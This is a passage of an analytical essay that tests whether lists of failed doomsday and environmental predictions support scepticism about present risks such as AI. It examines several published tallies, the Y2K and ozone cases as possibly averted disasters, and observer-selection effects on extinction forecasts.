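| Deffeyes | World oil production peaks | End of 2005 | Failed |

Only von Foerster predicted the end of the species, and his prediction was conditional and partly a joke. Ehrlich wrote that without birth control mankind would "breed itself into oblivion", but he set no date. In his 1970 broadcast, he predicted at least the collapse of civilisation. The engineer Richard Duncan, in his "Olduvai theory", argued from energy use per person that industrial civilisation would end by about 2030, and he expected permanent blackouts to begin around 2012. The others predicted mass death in some countries, a smaller population, or expensive fuel.

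A count of only predictions that humanity or civilisation will end therefore excludes most of the best-known failures here. A sceptic could keep them by widening the class to include forecasts of mass famine, but some of those forecasts came true, so Alexander's objection would apply. In March 1984 the Ethiopian government's relief commission told foreign donors that more than five million people were at risk of starving. The donors were slow to respond, and hundreds of thousands died.

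Like Miller's three dates in 1844, these failures are not independent of each other. Ehrlich praised the Paddocks' book and adopted their plan for sorting hungry countries, and he later endorsed *The Limits to Growth*. Campbell, Laherrère and Deffeyes all applied Hubbert's idea.

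## Learning from existing tallies

Most people who cite the record of failed predictions borrow someone else's list, so the list's faults become faults in their argument. The best-known lists include an encyclopedia page that anyone can edit, a think tank's collection of newspaper clippings, and two academic studies.

### Wikipedia's dates

The longest list in common use is Wikipedia's "List of dates predicted for apocalyptic events". *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), an opinion column in South Africa's Daily Friend, took its figure of 190 apocalyptic forecasts from that list. By October 2026 the list had about 200 entries. The predicted date had passed for roughly 180 of them, and most of the others were prophecies for later dates or scientific estimates of far-off events such as the death of the Sun.

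The page's stated subject is the extinction of humanity, the collapse of civilisation or the destruction of the planet. Volunteers add cases and cite a published source for most, but nobody searches the historical record systematically. More than two-fifths of the expired predictions fall in the twentieth century, probably because more evidence survives from then. Nearly all the predictions are religious or occult. The page omits Bertrand Russell's forecast for the end of 2000 and Paul Ehrlich's for 1985, although both concerned the collapse of civilisation or something worse.

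Several rows contain no prediction. Emanuel Swedenborg claimed that the Last Judgement took place in 1757 in the spiritual world, which nobody could check. In 1780 New Englanders took a sudden darkness, caused mostly by smoke from forest fires, for a sign of the end. In 1806 Mary Bateman of Leeds wrote "Christ is coming" on eggs in corrosive ink and put them back inside the hen. Other rows concern events smaller than the end of the world, such as a Soviet attack on the south-eastern United States.

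Five men also account for 18 of the 180 rows. Herbert Armstrong, Edgar Whisenant and Harold Camping have four each, and Cotton Mather and Ronald Weinland have three each. These repeats make the page's length a poor measure of how many independent predictions there have been, but the page is still good evidence that people have set dates for the end for many centuries and that all of them were wrong.

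### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's clippings

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) published a list of failed environmental predictions on 18 September 2019, just before a global climate strike. CEI is a free-market think tank that campaigns against climate regulation. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled the list from old news stories. The Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) says the list has 30 predictions and quotes the compilers' claim that no apocalyptic prediction "with due dates as of today" had come true.

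Ebell and Milloy chose stories that were alarming and, in their judgement, wrong, but they gave the newspaper and date for most entries, which makes the list unusually easy to check. In *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century*, Ebell calls most of the predictions "hilarious in hindsight" and asks whether there is any reason to believe the current ones.

The list cannot answer that question because it excludes predictions that came true. Hugo (2022) made this point in *Many climate predictions do come true*, responding to the commentator Charlie Kirk's claim that environmentalists' climate predictions never come true. For example, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched what happened. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for differences between actual and assumed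 emissions. None of these projections predicted doom, but most of CEI's entries didn't either.

Including only failed predictions in a list does less harm when the predictions are about extinction. No such list can include a prediction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it, so the selection can distort only the number of failures and the kinds of people who appear to make them. In a list of predictions about floods, famines or melting ice, it also hides the predictions that came true.

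CEI's entries overlap heavily too. About seven concern global cooling and five the loss of Arctic sea ice. Three of the first four come from Ehrlich. The list's highlights in The Washington Times (2019) include a 1974 story about gases destroying the ozone layer, a real process that governments later acted to stop.

Other compilers have copied CEI's list. The Madera Tribune's *Disaster predictions that haven't come true* (2019) reprinted 41 predictions compiled by John Nolte of Breitbart. They open with CEI's entries in the same order, including a 1980 story mistakenly placed before one from 1978. An older list of 107 predictions began as a comment by a reader called Sasha on a sceptical blog. Watts (2014) turned the comment into a post, *The big list of failed climate predictions*, and a copy became a supporting document for a US congressional hearing in March 2022. Its first entry is a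 forecast of milder winters. Someone who sees all these lists may think that several people reached the same result independently.

### Five entries recoded

The following five entries from CEI's list have well-documented original wording. They are not a random sample, so the share of them that fails can't be used to estimate the share that fails in the rest of the list.

CEI's heading for one of Ehrlich's predictions is "Everyone will disappear in a cloud of blue steam by 1989". Williams (2019), in *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, quotes more of what Ehrlich told the *New York Times* in August 1969: everyone would be gone within 20 years "unless we're extremely lucky". CEI's heading omits this exception, but it doesn't help Ehrlich much, because any forecaster whose deadline has passed could say that everyone had been lucky. Read literally, Ehrlich predicted human extinction by 1989,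 and the prediction failed.

The second entry is a *Washington Post* story from July 1971 about a coming ice age. It reported a calculation by S. I. Rasool of NASA and Stephen Schneider that if the amount of dust and other particles in the air quadrupled, the Earth's surface might cool by as much as 3.5 °C, which could trigger an ice age if it lasted several years. Rasool thought this might be 50 or 60 years away. The story is not an expired prediction of doom, because the particles did not quadruple and the earliest deadline was 2021, two years after CEI published its list. The Examiner article repeats the date 2021 but doesn't mention that it fell after the list was published. The calculation was still poor, since Rasool and Schneider greatly underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

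In the third, the climate scientist James Hansen supposedly predicted that New York's West Side Highway would be under water by 2019. The journalist Bob Reiss had asked him in 1988 what the view from his office window might look like in the future. Recalling the conversation to *Salon* in 2001, Reiss said the period was 20 or 30 years. But according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, Reiss had asked Hansen to speculate about 40 years ahead with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. The deadline is therefore 2028, and carbon dioxide is nowhere near double. A commenter on the site objected that flooding within 40 years still sounds implausible. That is a fair criticism of Hansen's judgement, but he was speculating about a flooded road, not the end of the world.

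The fourth heading is "Rising seas to 'obliterate' nations by 2000". Associated Press' *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (1989) reported a warning that entire nations could disappear if the warming trend was "not reversed by the year 2000". The year 2000 was the deadline for action, and the story gave no date for the flooding. It mentioned a sea level rise of up to three feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Rising Sea Levels Threaten Pacific Atolls, Scientists Say* (1988) had reported that a rise of that size was expected within a century. The warning came from Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* points out that he was not a climate scientist. Brown also expected the world to warm by 1 to 7 degrees Fahrenheit in thirty years. It warmed by about 1 degree, at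 the bottom of his range, but that forecast isn't on the list.

The last entry is a prediction, from a December 2009 *USA Today* story, that the Arctic would be free of ice by 2014. Al Gore had said some models gave a 75% chance of an ice-free North Pole during some summer months within five to seven years. He attributed this to Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who said he did not know how Gore had arrived at the figure. Some ice survived every summer up to 2016, so the forecast failed, though Gore had allowed a 25% chance that it would. CEI lists a similar 2008 warning from Gore and a 2013 story about Maslowski's own estimate as separate failures.

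| CEI's entry | What was to happen | Condition or hedge | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue steam, 1969 | Human extinction | "Unless we're extremely lucky" | 1989 | Failed |
| Ice age, 1971 | An ice age | If particles in the air quadruple | 2021 to 2031 | Condition not met |
| West Side Highway, 1988 | A flooded road | If carbon dioxide doubles | 2028 | Not due |
| Vanishing nations, 1989 | Loss of some low-lying countries | If warming is not reversed by 2000 | None | Open |
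| Arctic ice, 2009 | No sea ice for part of the summer | 75% chance | 2014 to 2016 | Failed |

Two of the five failed, and only Ehrlich's concerned the end of humanity.

Compilers of other lists make the same mistakes. The Heritage Foundation's *Warming Up to the Cold Facts About Climate* quotes the biologist George Wald as saying in 1970 that civilisation would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken". In the next paragraph, it ignores the condition and says that nearly everything would have crumbled by 2000 if Wald had been right. Before scoring the claim, a compiler has to determine whether enough action was taken to meet his condition.

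Deadlines for action are the hardest predictions to score. *A Short History Of Climate Alarm*, published by Net Zero Watch, a British group that opposes climate policy, collects warnings by the future King Charles. In 2015 he said there were 35 years left to save the planet, in 2019 that the next 18 months would be decisive, and in 2020 that there were ten years left and later that it was "the last hour". Net Zero Watch comments that the world has not ended as predicted. But Charles was giving dates after which it would be too late to prevent a disaster, and the disaster itself could come much later. His deadlines do conflict with each other. In July 2009 he had said that only 96 months remained, and if that was true, it was already too late by July 2017 and he had no reason to announce another deadline. The moving deadlines suggest that Charles is a poor judge of timing, but they don't show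 how much warming the world can withstand.

### Rode and Fischbeck's 79 forecasts

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970 to study how extreme forecasts affect scientists' credibility. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that the predicted dates for 48 of them (61%) had passed by the end of 2020. In the summary, Fischbeck says that all 48 were wrong and that many had been stated with no uncertainty about the date.

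*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) is a more careful tally than CEI's because it includes the 31 forecasts that were not yet due and records whether each forecast came from a scientist, whether it mentioned uncertainty, and how much attention it received online. Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, but that forecasts which mentioned it had a smaller presence online. So anyone who collects predictions by searching the web or old headlines will tend to find the overconfident ones first. Rode and Fischbeck's own collection may have the same bias.

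The 48 failures are harder to interpret. Rode's examples include Charles's warnings that ecosystems would collapse irretrievably unless people acted, so at least some of the expired dates seem to have been deadlines for action. Counting those as wrong because the world is still here would repeat Net Zero Watch's mistake.

The expired forecasts are also unrepresentative of the whole set. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that had expired were made later and predicted disaster within about twenty years. A forecast made in 2005 about 2100 could not have expired yet. If rash people tend to choose near dates and careful people distant ones, most of the early failures will come from rash people. The average gap between a forecast and its predicted disaster barely changed over the half-century, at 22 years for the 11 early forecasts and 21 years for the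 later ones. That suggests the forecasters were choosing a period that would alarm people rather than counting down to a fixed date, although the early and later forecasters were mostly different people.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a climate apocalypse will happen. It cannot show how often scientific warnings about the climate are wrong, because Rode and Fischbeck did not collect most of those warnings, which are not apocalyptic.

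### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner instead started with cases that other people had called false alarms and checked whether they were. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before science has proved it. Critics say this leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner found 88 alleged examples by searching the literature on science policy and interviewing specialists on regulation.

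An allegation had to pass several tests before they accepted it:

1. A government must have regulated the supposed hazard. If people raised an alarm and no government acted, it is an "unregulated alarm".
2. The government must have acted as a precaution, before the evidence was settled.
3. Later evidence must have shown that the regulation was unnecessary. If the hazard exists after all, it is a "real risk". If scientists still disagree, "the jury is still out".
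4. The complaint must be that the original risk was absent or trivial. If the real objection is that the regulation created a different danger, the case is a "risk-risk trade-off".

Only four of the 88, or about 5%, passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on food irradiation, and the measures against southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that attacks maize. The mistakes mainly cost money, but the swine flu campaign also caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people ignored.

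The 5% measures how reliable the accusers are under these tests, not the share of warnings that are false, because the 88 cases are all accusations of false alarm. The first test also makes the study unsuitable for judging people who predict doom. No government regulated anything because of Miller's date or Camping's, so both would count as unregulated alarms, and a record of nothing but such failed prophecies would contain no false positives. The test makes sense for a study of unnecessary regulation, but a study of forecasters has to count alarms that governments ignored.

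### Did their sympathies bias the result?

Hansen and Tickner were sympathetic to the precautionary principle. Tickner had co-written a handbook on putting it into practice, and their chapter opened a volume whose editors wanted governments to use it more. They also suggest that the large number of mistaken accusations may partly reflect a deliberate strategy by industry. This doesn't make their finding wrong, but it is a reason to check the steps where their sympathies could have affected it.

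Uncounted false alarms are most likely to be in the category "the jury is still out". It is very hard to prove that a substance is harmless, so many groundless fears could stay there indefinitely. Someone from the CEI might have counted a fear as a false alarm once several large studies had found no harm. Neither rule is obviously correct, and the choice could change the total a good deal.

The comparison with ignored warnings is weaker still. Hansen and Tickner put each alleged false alarm through strict tests, but the agency chose its case studies of ignored warnings on the advice of editors, an advisory board and scientific bodies, and had them written by people who had already studied the hazard at length. The harm from leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan are beyond dispute. But the same volume has a chapter of "early warnings" about mobile phones and brain tumours,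 whose lead author, Lennart Hardell, had himself reported such a link. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no association. The volume could therefore include disputed warnings but not count disputed false alarms. The agency had no basis for saying which kind of error is more common, because it never took a sample of warnings and followed each one to its outcome.

So Hansen and Tickner's tally is biased in the opposite direction to CEI's, but the bias probably does less damage. They took their cases from opponents, named the categories they sorted them into, and published the four that went against their own side. Critics can re-sort the same 88 cases by another rule. Nobody can repair CEI's list that way, because CEI never collected the successful predictions.

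### A protocol for a fair list

A compiler who wanted to avoid these faults could proceed as follows.

1. Write the rule for inclusion before looking for cases. For the argument about AI, admit only end-of-world predictions, note what each one says will end, and keep famines and floods in a separate list.
2. Choose where to search without regard to outcomes. One way is to read every issue of certain newspapers in randomly chosen years. Another is to take a list of forecasters that somebody else drew up for a different purpose and collect everything they predicted.
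3. Register predictions before they fall due. Fabius Maximus (2018), a blog critical of climate alarm, proposed doing this for climate forecasts whose dates were approaching. Nobody can then leave out the ones that succeed.
4. Find the earliest full text and copy the exact words, including every "if", "could" and "unless". If only a second-hand report survives, say so.
5. Record the date of the disaster separately from any deadline for preventing it.
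6. Score each case as happened, failed, not due, condition not met or impossible to score. Note near misses in their own column.
7. Link predictions by the same person, or from the same calculation, so that Miller's dates or Gore's don't pass for independent evidence.
8. Have two people with opposing sympathies code every case separately, and publish their disagreements.

The last step needs a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If each coder marks 90% of the cases as failures at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

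κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agree on 90% of cases, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. In a list made up mostly of failures, the few disagreements may well be about the cases that matter most, such as a conditional warning that one coder calls a false alarm and the other calls a disaster averted.

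## Separating false alarms from averted disasters

A failed prediction of disaster is a false alarm if the disaster would not have happened even if nobody had acted. If people prevented the disaster, it was averted. Both cases look the same in a list of failed predictions, but only a long run of false alarms is a reason to relax.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They fast and repent, and God spares them. Jonah stated no conditions, so a strict scorer has to count the forecast as a failure, even though his warning prompted the repentance that saved the city.

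The American sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in a 1936 essay on why deliberate action has unexpected results. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes Merton identified, which include ignorance, error and public predictions. A prediction can be self-defeating if people who hear it change their behaviour and so make it false. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialists who believed it organised trade unions, which Merton thought had slowed or even stopped the process. But wages also rose in the United States, where socialists were weak, so the example is doubtful.

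The claim that a warning averted a disaster is easy to abuse, because it can be used to defend any failed prophecy. Dorothy Martin used it to explain why the flood she predicted never came, and Miller could have said that his followers' prayers had postponed the end of the world. Anyone who makes this claim therefore needs evidence beyond the absence of the disaster. Sceptics also need more evidence than that, because concluding that there was nothing to fear whenever nothing happened would make every successful vaccination campaign seem unnecessary.

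### What would have happened without the action?

Telling a false alarm from an averted disaster requires evidence from somewhere other than the place where people acted. Suppose action against a real danger works nine times in ten. The probability that no disaster happens is then 0.9 if the danger was real and 1 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the absence of a disaster hardly changes the odds between the two explanations.

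Places that faced the same predicted danger and did nothing are very informative, provided that other people's action did not protect them. Suppose such a place had a 5% chance of escaping by luck if the danger was real. If no disaster happens there, the likelihood ratio of real danger to false alarm is 0.05 / 1, which shifts the odds twentyfold towards a false alarm.

Timing can also help show whether a warning averted a disaster. Action that began before the warning was not a response to it, and action that came too late or was too weak did not prevent the disaster. Finally, laboratory tests and field measurements can independently confirm the mechanism behind a warning, whether or not the disaster occurred.

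If people averted a disaster for reasons other than the warning, the hazard was still real, but the forecaster deserves no credit for preventing it.

### The two-digit fault

The Y2K problem, or "millennium bug", is the best case for practising this test because countries prepared for it so unequally. Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, and many later programmers kept the habit. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells of a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, who received an invitation to join an infant class in 1992. She was born in "88", and

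92 − 88 = 4

In 2000 the same subtraction would give someone born in 1965 an age of −65. A payment card expiring in "00" would seem to have expired in 1900, and a list sorted by date would put 2000 before 1999.

Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. Or they could use "windowing", in which a program treats 00 to 19, say, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it only postponed the fault until the end of the window. People worried most about embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, because nobody knew how many of them used dates.

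### From a bump in the road to collapse

Predictions about the Y2K bug varied widely. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected no lasting effect on the economy. The Australian Treasury, according to The Canberra Times, thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. The Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North and others expected the bug to destroy modern society.

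John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response to Y2K, said afterwards that the world "as we knew it" would have ended if nobody had done any more work on the problem after early 1998. People did continue the work, so his claim was never tested. Only the unconditional forecast of collapse was an end-of-world prediction that could fail on 1 January 2000.

Estimates of Y2K spending are rough. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts spending in the United States at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates go up to $500 billion.

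### The faults that engineers found, and those they missed

Tests before 2000 are the best evidence that the Y2K fault was real, since they showed what unrepaired systems would do. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried the same thing at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

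Tests also showed that embedded systems were much safer than people had feared. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Thomas reports that about 4% of those 83, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee, the estimate was 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

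Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, most of them trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if the customer had kept a film for a hundred years, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. The repairs caused some of the faults. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and new software in Milwaukee filled the government pages of the telephone directory with errors.

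One failure was serious. In January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages. More than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Thomas says the mistake was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

### Quiggin's case against the spending

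In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that the fault existed and that vital systems needed repair. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means correcting faults as they appear, as people do with other bugs. He had said much the same in the Australian press in 1999, before the outcome was known.

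His main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and late that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Italy had only scattered faults, such as failures of court computers in Naples and Venice. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) reported that small firms that had done nothing also opened in January with few problems, although American officials had singled them out as the businesses at risk.

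Quiggin also thinks the outcome was predictable by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied there would be none in 2000.

That conclusion is hasty because, as with the office fire alarms, a record of zero does not imply a rate of zero. Accounting software handles future dates, so 1999 was a fair test of it, but Gartner expected embedded systems to fail mainly at the date change itself. Quiggin's separate argument about embedded systems is better. He argues that few designers would have built a machine that relied on knowing the date, because it would stop working whenever someone changed its battery.

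Quiggin argues that so many organisations spent so much because a manager who repaired everything ran no risk. If nothing went wrong, people would credit the repairs. A manager who waited could expect blame if anything failed, and in English-speaking countries probably a lawsuit. This argument explains how overspending could happen, but doesn't show that it did.

### Shared fixes and late repairs

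Defenders of the spending reply that Italy was not a true case of inaction, because software companies repaired products they sold worldwide and multinationals repaired their foreign plants. Nextgov (1999) reported the argument that American work had probably prevented faults abroad, since US airlines made up half of world aviation.

Starting late was also much easier than expected. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that the price of repairs had fallen from between $1 and $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents, because automatic tools had improved so much. Latecomers also knew by then which kinds of equipment were safe. Some set their clocks back, which hid the problem for a while.

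The center also disputes the claim that the laggards spent little. It divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for its number of computers. For 1999 this came to about $195 a line in the United States and $97 in Italy, only a twofold difference. But Americans had been paying for repairs for years by then. IDC, the research firm that supplied the figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 a line. Italy started so late that its 1999 spending was probably most of its total, so the true gap may be several times larger.

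Two other replies are weaker. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen attributes the calm in developing countries to their lower reliance on computers, but that hardly applies to Italy. According to Deseret News, Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had been too embarrassed to report computer faults. No doubt some were, but nobody could have hidden a nationwide power cut.

Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other people's repairs, Australia could have done so too, and saved much of its A$12 billion. This is a good argument that Australia spent too much. But it depends on the premise that someone had to make the repairs, so it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

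The faults suggest that preparation helped. In America, the customers who were charged twice had used shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software. The Senate committee also lists faults at more than 15% of small firms in France, compared with about 5% of private firms in Britain, which had prepared more. However, the two surveys may have counted different things, and business continued in both countries.

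"Fix on failure" works when a failure is obvious and somebody can repair it the same day. The error in the Down's syndrome tests went unnoticed for months. Quiggin would make exceptions for a few systems that have to run continuously, but the testing system would not have qualified, because it only had to calculate correctly.

Without any Y2K repairs, many payments, benefits and medical records would probably have gone wrong at once, and some people would have come to harm. Collapse was very unlikely, because few embedded chips were faulty and staff easily worked around the faults that did occur. But Italy shows only what happened to a country that did little repair work while others did a lot. Nobody observed a world without repairs or properly evaluated the spending. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

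### The ozone layer

The evidence about ozone is much stronger, although here there was no unprepared country to look at, since everyone shares one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle:

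Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and crop damage.

For a decade the ozone scare seemed to be fading. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "hole". Chemists worked out that icy clouds in the polar stratosphere speed up the release of chlorine, and in 1987 research flights into the hole showed that ozone was low exactly where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was high.

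In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has fallen slowly since.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which production of CFCs and similar gases kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. In the northern mid-latitudes, the summer ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled by 2060. By 2065, fair skin would burn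 in about five minutes in a city such as Washington.

*It's official*, a blog review of the study, notes that the model ignores how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have warmed the oceans. A bigger problem is that the model assumes nobody would have reacted for eighty years. People who got sunburned in five minutes would surely have demanded a ban, so the world it projects for 2065 was never likely.

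The evidence that the Montreal Protocol averted a disaster doesn't depend on those figures. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the protocol the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. A late ban would also have worked badly because, unlike date errors in software, which programmers can correct quickly, CFCs can't be removed from the stratosphere, and the main ones stay in the air for 50 to 100 years.

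A later breach of the controls confirmed that they matter. After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11, a banned gas, fell only half as fast as before. Scientists traced much of the slowdown to new emissions from eastern China, and the faster decline resumed once those emissions stopped.

Most ozone warnings were about cancer and crop damage, so they don't belong in a count of end-of-world predictions. But they show that scientists can be right about a hazard and still misjudge how well people will respond to it. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well.

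### Famine and nuclear war

Defenders of Ehrlich's famine forecasts sometimes say that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, prevented the famines he predicted. His book, *The Population Bomb*, deserves no credit for that, because the work was under way before it came out in 1968. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began the wheat research in 1943, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Earlier worries about population did help to motivate the foundations.

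The new seeds did prevent much hunger. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without them, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14% fewer calories by 2000, and food would have cost 35 to 66% more. Shortages on that scale would have killed many of the poorest people, but the estimate is not clear evidence that hundreds of millions would have starved by the 1980s. Farmers would also have ploughed more land and governments imported more grain.

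Fear of nuclear war changed policy. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in October 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him very depressed, and the following January he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the nuclear winter studies had spurred him to act.

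None of this shows that a war would have happened without the fear, since there was only one Cold War and there is nothing to compare it with. Fear also increased the danger at times. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of a surprise attack, which made a false alarm more likely to end badly.

### Verdicts

The confidence in the last column is a judgement about the verdict, not a calculated probability.

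| Predicted disaster | Verdict | Did warnings prompt the action? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's flood, 1954 | False alarm | No relevant action | Almost certain |
| Y2K ends modern society | False alarm | Mostly not; concern about ordinary faults did | Fairly high |
| Y2K disrupts payments, records and services | Partly averted, at more cost than necessary | Yes | Moderate |
| Severe loss of ozone | Averted | Yes | High |
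| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s and 1980s | Exaggerated, though new seeds averted serious hunger | Earlier warnings did in part; Ehrlich's did not | Moderate |
| Nuclear war between the superpowers | Undetermined | Yes, for some arms control | Low for any firmer verdict |

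## Allowing for the fact that only survivors can count

A list of past extinction predictions can contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been, because a success would leave nobody to record it. This distortion is called observer selection, and people who worry about AI often cite it when critics compare them to doomsday prophets. *Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post on how to answer such critics, accepts the comparison as a valid argument from past experience but calls it weak, partly because a prediction of extinction can be correct only once. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* goes further, saying that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

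### A thousand worlds

Imagine a thousand worlds, each with ten separate warnings of extinction over the centuries. If each warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, a world has a 99% chance of surviving all ten (0.999^10), so about 990 worlds are left. If each warning has a 1 in 5 chance of coming true, the chance of surviving all ten is 10.7% (0.8^10), and about 107 worlds are left.

| | Low risk | High risk |
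|---|---|---|
| Chance that each warning comes true | 0.1% | 20% |
| Worlds at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worlds that survive all ten warnings | 990 | 107 |
| Record that the survivors report | Ten failures out of ten | Ten failures out of ten |

A historian in one of the 107 worlds could follow every rule for compiling a fair list and still get the same result as a historian in one of the 990. She would be badly wrong to conclude that such warnings never come true, since they came true in almost nine-tenths of the worlds with the same risk as hers. Every survivor counts ten failures whatever the risk, so that count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which kind of world she lives in.

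The number of surviving worlds differs by a factor of about nine. Philosophers disagree about whether the historian can use the fact that her own world is one of them.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors systematically underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped them out. The title refers to the histories that leave no one to observe them. They wrote about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose risks scientists estimate from how often they have happened.

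In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and humans survive on 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. Observers who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

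The gap widens as the event gets deadlier. If nobody can survive an eruption, anyone alive to look will find none in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues say that people should then have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had used the same simple model to argue that we tend to underestimate the true risk. In *Nature* in 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out, with 99% confidence, that disasters typically sterilise a cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. Anyone able to consider the question would have to be on a planet that happened to escape.

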